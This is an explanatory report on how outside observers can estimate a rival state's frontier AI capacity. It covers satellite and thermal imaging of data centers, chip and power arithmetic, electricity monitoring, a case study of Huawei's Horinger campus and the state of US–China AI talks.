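# What Outside Observers Can Learn About a Rival State's Frontier AI Program

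## What can be inferred from outside

Outside assessment of a foreign AI program means estimating what a state's laboratories have built, and what they could build next, from evidence the state did not choose to hand over. It is a branch of intelligence analysis that borrows heavily from arms control, where governments have spent decades counting missiles and watching test sites from a distance. AI is harder to assess in one respect, because a photograph can show a missile silo but not the ability of software to find security flaws. Observers have to infer that ability from what they can observe, such as buildings, electricity, chips, people, papers and products.

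An AI *model* is a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers by *training* the model, which means passing huge amounts of text and other data through specialized chips for weeks or months and correcting the parameters a little at each step. They then *run* the model (engineers call this inference) to answer users or work through tasks. The same chips can often be used for both training and inference. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable in existence at a given moment.

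Suppose two rival states used to discuss these systems and test them together, but no longer do either. One of them must still judge how capable the other's program is.

### What access provides, and where US–China talks stand

Cooperative access is information that a state gives willingly, and some kinds reveal much more than others. Talks reveal the least, but *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports the view of former US officials that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Inspections reveal more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to detect any removal of chips. A data center could also log the work its chips do, and inspectors could rerun part of that work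 to check the log. Joint testing could let each side examine the other's models directly, provided it could be sure that the model being tested was the real one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that a state's declared uses of large-scale computing are what it says they are and checking that there are no undeclared uses. An observer without access can attempt only the second task, because there is no declaration to check, and must do so without a declared total to compare against.

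The United States and China have official AI talks in December 2026, but they are shallow. The two governments agreed on a new round in May and held a first session within their trade consultations in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later they formally established an AI dialogue, set its next exchange for November and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and, by Bessent's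 account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That story mentions no session of the dialogue, and it is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. None of these announcements provides for joint testing, declarations of computing power or visits to data centers, so each country already depends mostly on what it can see from outside to answer technical questions about the other's program.

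### Signatures and odds

A trace counts as a *signature* of some feature if it is more likely when the program has that feature than when it does not. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{trace} \mid \text{feature})}{P(\text{trace} \mid \text{no feature})}$$

The observer then multiplies the odds held beforehand by the ratio, following Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

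In an example with invented numbers, an analyst thinks a large program and a small one are equally likely. She believes that a new high-voltage line to a remote site would turn up 60% of the time if the program were large and 20% of the time if it were small, a ratio of 3. If she sees the line, her odds of a large program rise from even to three to one, or a probability of 75%. A colleague who started with odds of one to nine moves to three to nine, or 25%. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and they disagree because they started with different odds.

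The absence of a trace is also evidence. If the rival hides nothing, no line appears in 40% of cases with a large program and 80% of cases without one, so finding no line lowers the analyst's even odds to one to two. Suppose instead that a large program conceals its line half the time, so that the trace appears in only 30% of cases. Seeing the line then has a ratio of only 1.5, and not seeing it has a ratio of 70 to 80, which hardly changes the odds. Concealment weakens both kinds of evidence, but it most weakens the inference drawn from finding nothing.

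Real traces are often ambiguous because several explanations predict them about equally well. In the interview that AsiaOne carried, Bessent remarked on a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under license. He linked this to China's effort to build its own chips, and added that he thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. One would expect few orders if Chinese chips were nearly good enough, but also if they were poor and Beijing was pushing buyers towards them anyway, or if buyers had some other route to Nvidia hardware. The low orders are therefore weak evidence about how good Chinese chips are, with a likelihood ratio not far from one.

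Secrecy is also ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that under an agreement with inspections, a refusal to cooperate could count as a presumed violation, as it can in nuclear non-proliferation. Without an agreement, a state has many ordinary reasons to keep foreigners out of a data center, so observers can infer almost nothing from being refused access.

### From building to capability

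The usual chain of inference runs from building to power, chips, compute, training run, model and capability. *Compute* is the computing capacity of AI chips, or the amount of calculation done with them. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is measured by its total number of FLOP. (FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second.) In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the most powerful systems of that year at roughly $10^{25}$ FLOP, and later runs have exceeded this. The H100-equivalent, or H100e, expresses any stock of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that went on sale in 2022, with the same total peak speed on paper. This unit is convenient but crude, because it leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which both affect how fast a cluster trains in practice.

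An observer can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, assuming that the site is an AI data center and that the cooling equipment is a fair guide to the electricity it uses. For an imaginary site, the estimate might be 125 megawatts. Subtracting cooling and other overhead might leave 100 megawatts of *IT power* for the servers. The observer then assumes that the halls are full and guesses which chips fill them. An H100 with its share of the server and network needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site could hold about 70,000 of them.

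Converting the number of chips to compute is the easiest step, if the guess about the chip was right. An H100 peaks at about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s in the number format common in training, so the whole site would peak at about $7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s. If the site uses a chip with half the speed per watt, the total is half as large, but an observer couldn't tell from the building's appearance.

Inferences beyond this point are less certain. The size of a training run depends on how many of the chips it used, what fraction of their peak speed they reached, and how long it ran. Satellite images show none of these. The table shows two calculations of training run size for the same site.

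| | Generous assumptions | Cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at the site | 70,000 H100e | 70,000 H100e |
| Share of chips in the run | 100% | 30% |
| Fraction of peak speed reached | 40% | 30% |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 60 days |
| Size of the run | $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |

Neither column is silly, and the results differ almost sevenfold with no error at all in the chip count.

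To get from the run to a model, the observer assumes that the run succeeded, that it was one big run rather than a thousand experiments, and that this developer gets as much out of each operation as the developers whose models are used for comparison. It may not, since algorithmic efficiency differs between laboratories and over time. The last step, from model to capability, requires the observer to decide which abilities count and to make an assumption about how the owner uses the model, because the same model does better on hard problems with good tools and more computing time per answer.

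Errors compound along the chain. Suppose each of the four links from building to training run can be off by a factor of 1.5. If all four err in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of $1.5^4$, or about five. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is a factor of about $1.5^{\sqrt{4}}$, or 2.25. Which case applies depends on whether one mistaken belief, for instance about the type of chip, affects several links.

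Scher and Thiergart argue that tracking chips through their supply chain is more reliable than searching for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips or the machinery used to produce them, so there are fewer places to watch. Covert sites may also be hard to find, and developers are getting better at distributed training, in which several data centers work on one model. Sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run without any single building looking unusual. Their argument applies to agreements that ban large runs, which give states a motive to scatter them. Where no such ban exists, they expect large runs to stay in a few big data centers, so searching for buildings makes more sense.

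If the rival releases a model, anyone who can use it can also test it directly, and then use the chip count to check the result rather than as the basis for it.

### Four different questions

"How advanced is their program?" bundles together at least four questions, and evidence that is good for one can be nearly useless for another.

*Capacity* is what the state could do with the hardware it has. Outside observation is strongest here because the hardware is large and uses a lot of electricity, and somebody had to make, buy and ship it.

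*Activity* is what the hardware is doing now. A cluster of 70,000 chips may be training a frontier model, serving a popular chatbot, running thousands of small experiments or standing half idle. Training on many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering questions in text does, but most of that traffic stays inside the building. Scher and Thiergart judge that classifying a cluster's work from non-invasive measurements such as power consumption would be difficult against a state that wants to mislead. They add that temporary access to the code would help by supplying correctly labeled examples to learn from. An observer who has lost access has no such examples from the rival's own machines.

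*Capability* is what the resulting models can do. Tests of a released model establish only a minimum, because the developer may have better models it hasn't released.

*Intention* is what the leadership means to do with the program, and hardware is very poor evidence of it. For example, after Shenzhen, Bessent described an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved. A satellite image of a data center would look the same whether both governments kept to that understanding or neither did. Analysts who infer intention directly from capacity ("they would not have built it unless they planned to...") are relying on a theory of the rival's motives, which they ought to defend separately.

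### Where the evidence comes from

*National technical means* is the arms-control term for a state's own methods of watching another without its consent, chiefly satellites and signals interception. Some treaties forbid interference with these methods. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any method a government can use with little or no access, and list five: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The narrower sense is more useful here because satellites, trade records and informants fail in different ways.

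Much of the public knowledge about AI programs comes from *open-source research*, in which analysts outside government use material that anyone can obtain or buy. Commercial satellites now resolve details smaller than a meter. Wasil and colleagues cite a nuclear precedent in which the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial images to reveal new tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur test site. Others can also check an outsider's estimate, which is rarely possible with a classified one.

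*Commercial data* covers business records such as customs entries, large payments and equipment orders. If a region imports many more AI chips than its known data centers could use, the extra chips may be at an undiscovered site, in a warehouse or with a reseller.

*Human sources* include employees, contractors and even local residents. They can supply facts missing from the middle of the chain, such as that a training run failed in its sixth week. But it is hard to get them to talk and to know whether to believe them. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as unclear, because it depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are.

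Each of these sources has a known countermeasure. A state can put a data center underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, or place it inside a power plant so that its power consumption does not stand out. It can buy chips through shell companies, make its own, or tell very few people about the program. Wasil and colleagues give these examples and argue that combining methods covers the gaps in each. That seems broadly right, because a state that buries a data center still needs chips, and buying them through a shell company does not hide the power lines. Defeating several methods at once is much harder for the rival than defeating one.

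Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about observing from a distance. They class satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their main methods of verification. They say a state may be able to do national intelligence work alone, but that its effectiveness is unclear. But their standard is demanding, because they ask what would make a state confident that a determined cheater had broken no rules. Odds of three to one don't meet that standard, though they are still quite useful to a government deciding how much to spend on its own defenses.

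## Data centers seen from above

Public researchers have made the most progress on the first steps, estimating a data center's power from its building, and the number of chips from its power. The research group Epoch AI tracks 96 large AI data centers, most of them in the United States, and its *Methodology* explains how it makes estimates from satellite photographs. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and the machines that remove this heat from the building usually stand outdoors, where a satellite can see them. An analyst can count those machines to roughly estimate the site's power, then divide by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips.

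### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, data halls and warehouses both look like large boxes with flat, pale roofs. To identify data centers, Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features. Rectangular cooling units with fans on top crowd the roof or line the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a regular row beside the building. A substation, which lowers the voltage of grid power, sits nearby. Even sites that start on their own gas turbines almost always connect to the grid eventually. A warehouse of the same size has only trucks and loading areas around its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

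These features look different from country to country. An American substation is usually an open gray lot full of equipment. A Chinese substation is often inside a plain rectangular building with only the cables showing, so an analyst trained on American sites could easily miss it.

How sharp the image must be depends on what the analyst wants to know.

| Width of one pixel | What an analyst can make out |
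|---|---|
| 10 meters | Cleared land, new buildings, the date when a roof goes on |
| 50 centimeters | Data halls, rows of generators, substations, the large fans of cooling towers |
| 30 centimeters or less | The small fans on each air-cooled chiller |

The European Sentinel-2 satellites supply free, frequent images at ten-meter resolution. Analysts can use them to follow construction, then buy a high-resolution image once there is something to count. A recent one costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, and clouds can spoil it. Before the roof goes on, analysts can sometimes tell from the foundations how many rows of racks (the cabinets that hold the servers) the owner plans to install.

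Repeated images are a good way to check announcements. The builder Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found an image from April 3 in which part of the site still lacked foundations. It judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August.

Images are much less useful for finding a site in the first place. Epoch AI starts from news stories, company statements, permits and other people's databases. Its researchers read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, searched the county for freshly cleared land, and then compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Such leads are scarcer in a country where companies and local officials publish less.

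It is harder to tell an AI data center from one that stores email and bank records, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can do it. The best available clue is how densely the cooling equipment is packed, because AI servers draw far more power per square meter than ordinary ones. But cryptocurrency mines also produce a lot of heat, so analysts need documents to support the clue. It is also less useful at small sites because, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a data center of around one megawatt uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

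### From fans to chips

To learn how much heat a cooling unit can remove, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of products and fitted statistical models to them. The inputs are things an analyst can measure in an image, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. The rest is arithmetic:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

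Cooling equipment removes heat from lighting and power supplies as well as from servers, so its capacity should be somewhat larger than the power of the servers alone. The *cooling overhead* accounts for this difference.

A facility's total power is its IT power multiplied by its *peak power usage effectiveness* (peak PUE). Ordinary PUE is the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Peak PUE compares power capacities instead, and tends to be slightly higher because cooling draws the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better information. An analyst who mistook total power for IT power would therefore overcount the chips by 20 to 40%.

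The second formula goes from power to chips:

$$\text{chip quantity} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{chip power} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{IT overhead}}$$

*Server overhead* covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. *IT overhead*, which Epoch AI sets at a factor of 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Together they double the power required per H100, from 0.7 kilowatts for the chip alone to the 1.4 kilowatts used earlier.

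Epoch AI converts the chips to H100e by comparing peak speeds in an 8-bit number format, which it believes most frontier training runs now use. An H100 reaches about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second in that format, twice the figure in the earlier worked example.

The type of chip is still hard to determine from satellite images. Owners sometimes disclose it. When they don't, Epoch AI assumes the building contains the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption were all hard to extract. Epoch AI's work since then answers them fairly well on power capacity,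 but their objection about chip type still holds.

### How large the errors are

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides an unusually good test of Epoch AI's model of cooling capacity. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute count as one cooling-tower ton, and one ton is 4,396 watts of heat. The permit figure therefore converts to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

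The permit confirms only the step from fans to cooling capacity. Estimating IT power from cooling capacity, which matters more for counting chips, needs other evidence. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW of IT power for the whole campus, and its *satellite explorer* gave 158 MW in May 2026, when a third building was almost complete. That works out to 79 MW per building. At a peak PUE of 1.2, each building would need about 95 MW in total, but its towers could remove more than twice that much heat. Spare towers and a margin for hot weather may explain part of the gap. At one campus, for instance, Epoch AI treats vapor from five of seven towers as a sign that a building is running close to full capacity.

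Judging by product specifications alone, actual cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. Where Epoch AI had other data to check against, such as a known number of chips, predictions were 77% to 118% of the reference figure. This range slightly overstates the model's accuracy because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same data. Epoch AI more cautiously says that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, there is therefore about an 80% chance that the true value is between roughly 71 and 140 MW.

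Misidentifying cooling equipment can distort a power estimate much more than miscounting it. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts. Air-cooled condensers remove much less heat for the same fan area because no water evaporates in them. Epoch AI caught the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size, but the same mistake might have gone unnoticed if it had turned 100 megawatts into 200.

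The best protection is a second source. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six, which put total power at between 139 and 190 MW a building, and it settled on 147. Substations can also help. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility had labeled one planned substation as 150 MW, and the Federation of American Scientists inferred from its similar size that another would supply about the same. The utility's own announcement later confirmed this. Cooling equipment alone had given a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for that site, against a published 300. (The guide's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so it isn't a fully independent check.)

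### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the best public example of the whole method applied to a Chinese site. Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, and the region has plentiful electricity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate, published on November 12.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In an August 18 image, roofs in the South zone are dense with cooling towers and chillers. In the North zone, one roof has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor has no visible cooling equipment. The equipment in both zones had not changed for at least six months, so the North zone was probably not just waiting for a delivery. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone's buildings were unlikely to hold powerful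 AI chips and left them out of their estimate. Multiplying the capacity of a typical building by the number of buildings would have badly overestimated the campus's AI capacity. Huawei's documents provide separate evidence of AI use because they describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

That left four buildings, two in the South zone and two in the West. The cooling model put their combined IT power at 286 MW. If the usual uncertainty factor of 1.4 applies, the range is about 200 to 400 MW. The four buildings share a design, so an error in reading one type of cooling tower would probably repeat on every roof rather than average out.

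Cottier and Bye next had to decide which of the four buildings were running, since all of them looked finished from outside. One image showed what seemed to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans had colored "ghosts", because satellites record different colors at slightly different moments and a turning blade appears in a different place in each color. They counted three buildings as running and expected the fourth to start by December. Moving fans are good evidence that a building is in use, but weak evidence of how heavily it is used, because fans also turn when the racks are half full.

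The 286 MW figure is what the cooling equipment could support with every rack full in all four buildings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database page for the site, gives lower figures because it accounts for empty racks: 170 MW now and 216 MW once the fourth building is running. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported rack occupancy rate for the Horinger New Area. Applied to 286 MW, that rate gives about 217 MW. The 170 MW estimate covers only the occupied racks in the three running buildings.

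The occupancy rate is an average for the district. Huawei may fill its flagship site faster than its neighbors fill theirs, or more slowly if chips are scarce.

Cottier and Bye inferred that the first building holds mostly Ascend 910C chips with some older 910Bs, and that the others hold only 910Cs. They based this on Huawei's chip sales over time, allowing four months between sale and installation. This gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs provide 80,000 H100e and the total is 81,000. As a plausibility check, the campus would have used about 11% of the 910Cs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei had sold by the end of March.

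The 90% interval spans almost a factor of four, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, because it combines uncertainty about the chips with uncertainty about the power. If every rack in the three buildings were full, the central estimate would rise to about 107,000, which is still inside the interval.

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has more than any other AI data center in the world.

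| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| H100e per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power capacity. The rest of the gap in computing power, a factor of about 2.5, comes from the chips. If Huawei's racks held the same hardware as Colossus 2, the same 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100e, well above the top of Epoch AI's interval. Epoch AI therefore more or less assumes that the chips are Huawei's. That assumption is safe at Huawei's own campus, with Huawei's server documents, but it would be much less safe at a site whose owner could buy from several suppliers.

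The images also show new computing capacity before it is running. Earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation, and few other traces of a program give that much notice. A fifth AI building was under construction in August, and Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028 and bring the campus to 141,000 H100e. According to one unconfirmed report, the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings.

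Observers can date past events only approximately. Epoch AI's database page draws on seven high-resolution images. Building 4 still had a crane over it on March 5, 2026, and was running on May 12, so it opened sometime in the roughly ten weeks between. To estimate when the fourth AI building opened, Epoch AI took the date of a September local government notice that the owner had filed for completion and added three months for installing the servers.

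### What thermal images add

A thermal infrared image shows how warm a building is, which is more direct evidence of whether it is in use than an ordinary photograph of what has been built. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because a data center's chips and cooling run constantly.

The most relevant independent test involved another kind of secret facility, two North Korean nuclear reactors. *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared 29 sets of images taken by US Landsat satellites between January 2022 and March 2024 with other evidence of when the reactors were running. The images showed strong heat patterns in eight months, and at least one reactor was operating in each of them. In at least eight other months of operation, the pattern was weak or missing.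 CSIS suggests that Landsat's sensor may not be sensitive enough, that a reactor may have been running at low power, or that heat had not yet had time to build up.

If those rates carried over to data centers, a strong heat pattern would be good evidence that a site was running, while its absence would only halve the odds that it was. CSIS stresses that it found no false alarms, which is encouraging, but it describes only three interruptions in detail, so there were few chances for a false alarm to occur.

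The heat from a data center's computers can be faint in satellite readings, and a careless analyst could confuse it with warming caused by the building and pavement. In an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, the Uruguayan outlet Amenaza Roboto analyzed more than 32,000 Landsat temperature readings around a 12 MW data center in the town of Pando. It compared the years before construction with the years of operation and used two nearby warehouses as controls. The site had warmed by 2.1°C relative to its surroundings. About 0.2°C of that was background warming. Most of the rest came from replacing vegetation with a building, a parking lot and pavement, and only 0.32°C came from the servers and their cooling.

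Horinger has many times the power of Pando, so its signal should be easier to detect. But Landsat's thermal sensor has pixels 100 meters wide, which blur cooling equipment together with roofs and parking lots. SatVu's commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, resolves 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects this resolution to show useful detail on buildings. SatVu says that heat from rooftop chillers and transformers also shows which parts of a site are active and which are dormant. But SatVu is describing its own product, and its showcase site was a 700 MW cryptocurrency mine, as Space.com reported in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The image may well show which machines were running, but a site can give off that much heat without running any AI.

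Thermal images taken at close range can settle a specific dispute. In April 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at the first Colossus site were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which was fighting xAI over air pollution, commissioned a flight with a thermal camera. More than 30 turbines were running, according to the Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The Center was a party to the dispute, but hot turbines are hard to misread. A rival state would not permit such a flight over its territory, though satellites need no permission.

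Neither the Yongbyon study nor the Uruguayan one converts temperature into megawatts. Thermal images are therefore most useful for deciding whether to include a building in the total, and the power estimate still has to come from counting cooling units.

### Users, hidden cooling and missing sites

Even a perfect estimate of a site's chips wouldn't show who uses them. AI companies rent capacity from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a given site is often secret. This secrecy is a bigger problem when assessing a rival, because chips are also harder to identify when their owner is unknown. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100e and 221 MW of IT power, which would make it larger than Horinger. The chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Epoch AI estimates that they are Huawei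 Ascend 910Cs, but the evidence for this is weaker than it is for Huawei's own campus.

Some data centers have no visible cooling equipment to count. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design, which Epoch AI expects to become less practical as servers use more power in less space. Water-cooled chillers are also usually indoors, but their cooling towers are generally visible.

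American permits fill many of these gaps. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the application can include the number and size of the generators, blueprints and the owner's name. How much is published varies widely between countries and even between local governments. Epoch AI lists regulatory filings among its evidence for Google Omaha but not for Horinger or Ulanqab, where it relies on images, chip availability and what companies choose to disclose. The factor of 1.4 may be optimistic for China, because fewer documents are available there that could reveal a mistake like the one at Fairwater.

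A gap between chips sold and chips located is poor evidence of a secret program, because nobody has examined many of the sites. Epoch AI estimated that on December 3, 2026 its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. It got this figure by comparing the total for its sites with its separate estimate of all the AI chips sold. *How to Catch a GPU*, using earlier Epoch AI data, had given a share of 15%, so much of the capacity missing then had probably just not been examined. Many data centers below 100 MW are still missing from the database, and together they could hold a great deal of compute.

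Commercial researchers have mapped China more widely. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reported that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis was tracking more than 1,000 data centers there with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. That total isn't limited to AI, and outsiders can't easily check it because the full model is a paid product. The paper also reported that published estimates of China's data center capacity differed by a factor of 15, about ten times the typical error in estimating the power of a single well-photographed site.

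## Electricity use and the limits of concealment

Observers can also estimate a data center's size from its electricity, independently of its cooling equipment. The power supply must be planned, approved and built before the servers arrive, so evidence of it often appears early. But a site can have much more power available than it uses, and its power use alone doesn't show what the machines are doing.

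### Lines, generators and statistics

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, describes how the American grid divides power into smaller and smaller amounts. Transmission lines carry from tens of megawatts to more than a gigawatt. A distribution substation, which typically serves several neighborhoods, handles 10 to 100 MW, and each feeder line leaving it carries about 6 MW. A 100 MW data center is far too big for an ordinary feeder, so it needs high-voltage lines and its own substation. Satellites can photograph both, but a 3 MW site may not need either one.

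A substation's size limits how much power a site can take from the grid, but it is weak evidence of how much the site takes today, because owners often build for later expansion. Some sites also generate their own power. OpenAI's Abilene campus was designed to start on gas turbines and add a grid connection as it grew, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. An observer could underestimate such a site's power capacity by looking only at the grid connection, or overestimate it by adding the backup diesel generators to the main supply.

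Grid plans and lists of approved projects give the earliest warning, but developers can cancel or shrink a project after approval. Consumption statistics are firmer evidence but very coarse. Epoch AI's figures imply that China generates about 1,200 gigawatts on average, since 30 gigawatts is about 2.5% of the total. A data center drawing 120 megawatts would add only 0.01% to that, far too little to notice. Local figures could be more revealing. In a hypothetical district that uses 1 gigawatt on average, the same data center would raise consumption by 12%. However, a new aluminum smelter could cause the same increase, and the rival government compiles the statistics, so it could alter or withhold them.

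Writers on verification disagree about whether a state can monitor a rival's electricity use on its own. Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring among the methods that need no cooperation. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* says it requires the electricity company's help. They seem to be talking about different evidence, since anyone can buy images of a substation but the grid operator controls the meter readings.

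Those readings can reveal even small hidden loads. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility BC Hydro looked for gaps between the power entering its lines and the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each illegal site drew only 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a cluster of 16 H100s with its cooling. A government could search its own territory for hidden computing this way, but a foreign government would have to steal the readings or persuade someone to hand them over.

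### Announced, connected, drawn and used

Reports about data centers often give a figure in megawatts without specifying what it measures. *Announced* power is what the owner says the site will eventually have. *Connected* power is what the finished lines, substations and generators can deliver. *Drawn* power is what the site consumes at a given moment. Only part of that is *used for AI*, because a campus always needs cooling and may also house ordinary servers.

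These quantities can differ for years. Epoch AI dates each large project by its first site work, the first sign of live electrical load and the point at which it reaches a gigawatt, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Construction takes from just over one year to about 3.6 years.

A building that looks finished may still draw almost no electricity. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW data center building in Vineland whose owner had reportedly planned to start it up in October 2025. When SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, flew a drone with a thermal camera over the building, all the cooling units were on the roof, but the whole roof was cold. SynMax concluded that the building had no power yet.

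Determining what the machines are using their power for is harder still. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a way to recognize training from a meter on the site's supply. During training, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Answering users' questions produces a less regular one. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. When the simulated operator tried to hide the pattern, the method still detected at least 87% of runs from a full day of readings.

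Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility with many chips, and they warn that other equipment with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. The method also needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and that the operator can't tamper with. An agreement could provide for such a meter, but an observer without access can't install one.

### Two projects in Ulanqab

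Capacity figures for a single data center campus can differ widely. On August 6, 2026, the Chinese energy company Envision opened its Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026) gives a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts and room for a million AI chips. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate project* gives 800 megawatts, of which Envision had delivered the first 120.

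| Galaxy Campus | Power |
|---|---|
| Announced, full plan (Global Times) | 2,000 MW |
| Announced, campus (Tom's Hardware) | 800 MW |
| Delivered so far (Tom's Hardware) | 120 MW |
| Drawn | no figure in these reports |
| Used for AI | no figure in these reports |

The two announced power figures, 2 gigawatts and 120 megawatts, may refer to different phases. Two gigawatts would give each of a million chips 2 kilowatts, which is plausible for a chip with its share of the server and cooling. With 120 megawatts, each chip would get only 120 watts, and an H100 alone can use 700 watts. The million chips must therefore be a design capacity, and China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) describes only the building's "ability" to run them.

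If all 120 megawatts reached the servers, and the campus had as much computing power per megawatt as Huawei's at Horinger, it would hold about 58,000 H100e. That is about 6% of what a reader might infer from "a million chips". It is also an upper limit for this type of chip, because these reports don't show that the racks are full.

The campus also gets more than 80% of its electricity through direct connections to renewable sources, according to Global Times. Huxiu's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026) explains that such connections are easier to arrange in western Inner Mongolia because the region has its own grid company, separate from the national one. Electricity supplied this way may not show up in the grid company's sales, but wind turbines and their power lines are conspicuous. Adding up the turbines' rated power would overstate the supply, because they reach it only in strong wind.

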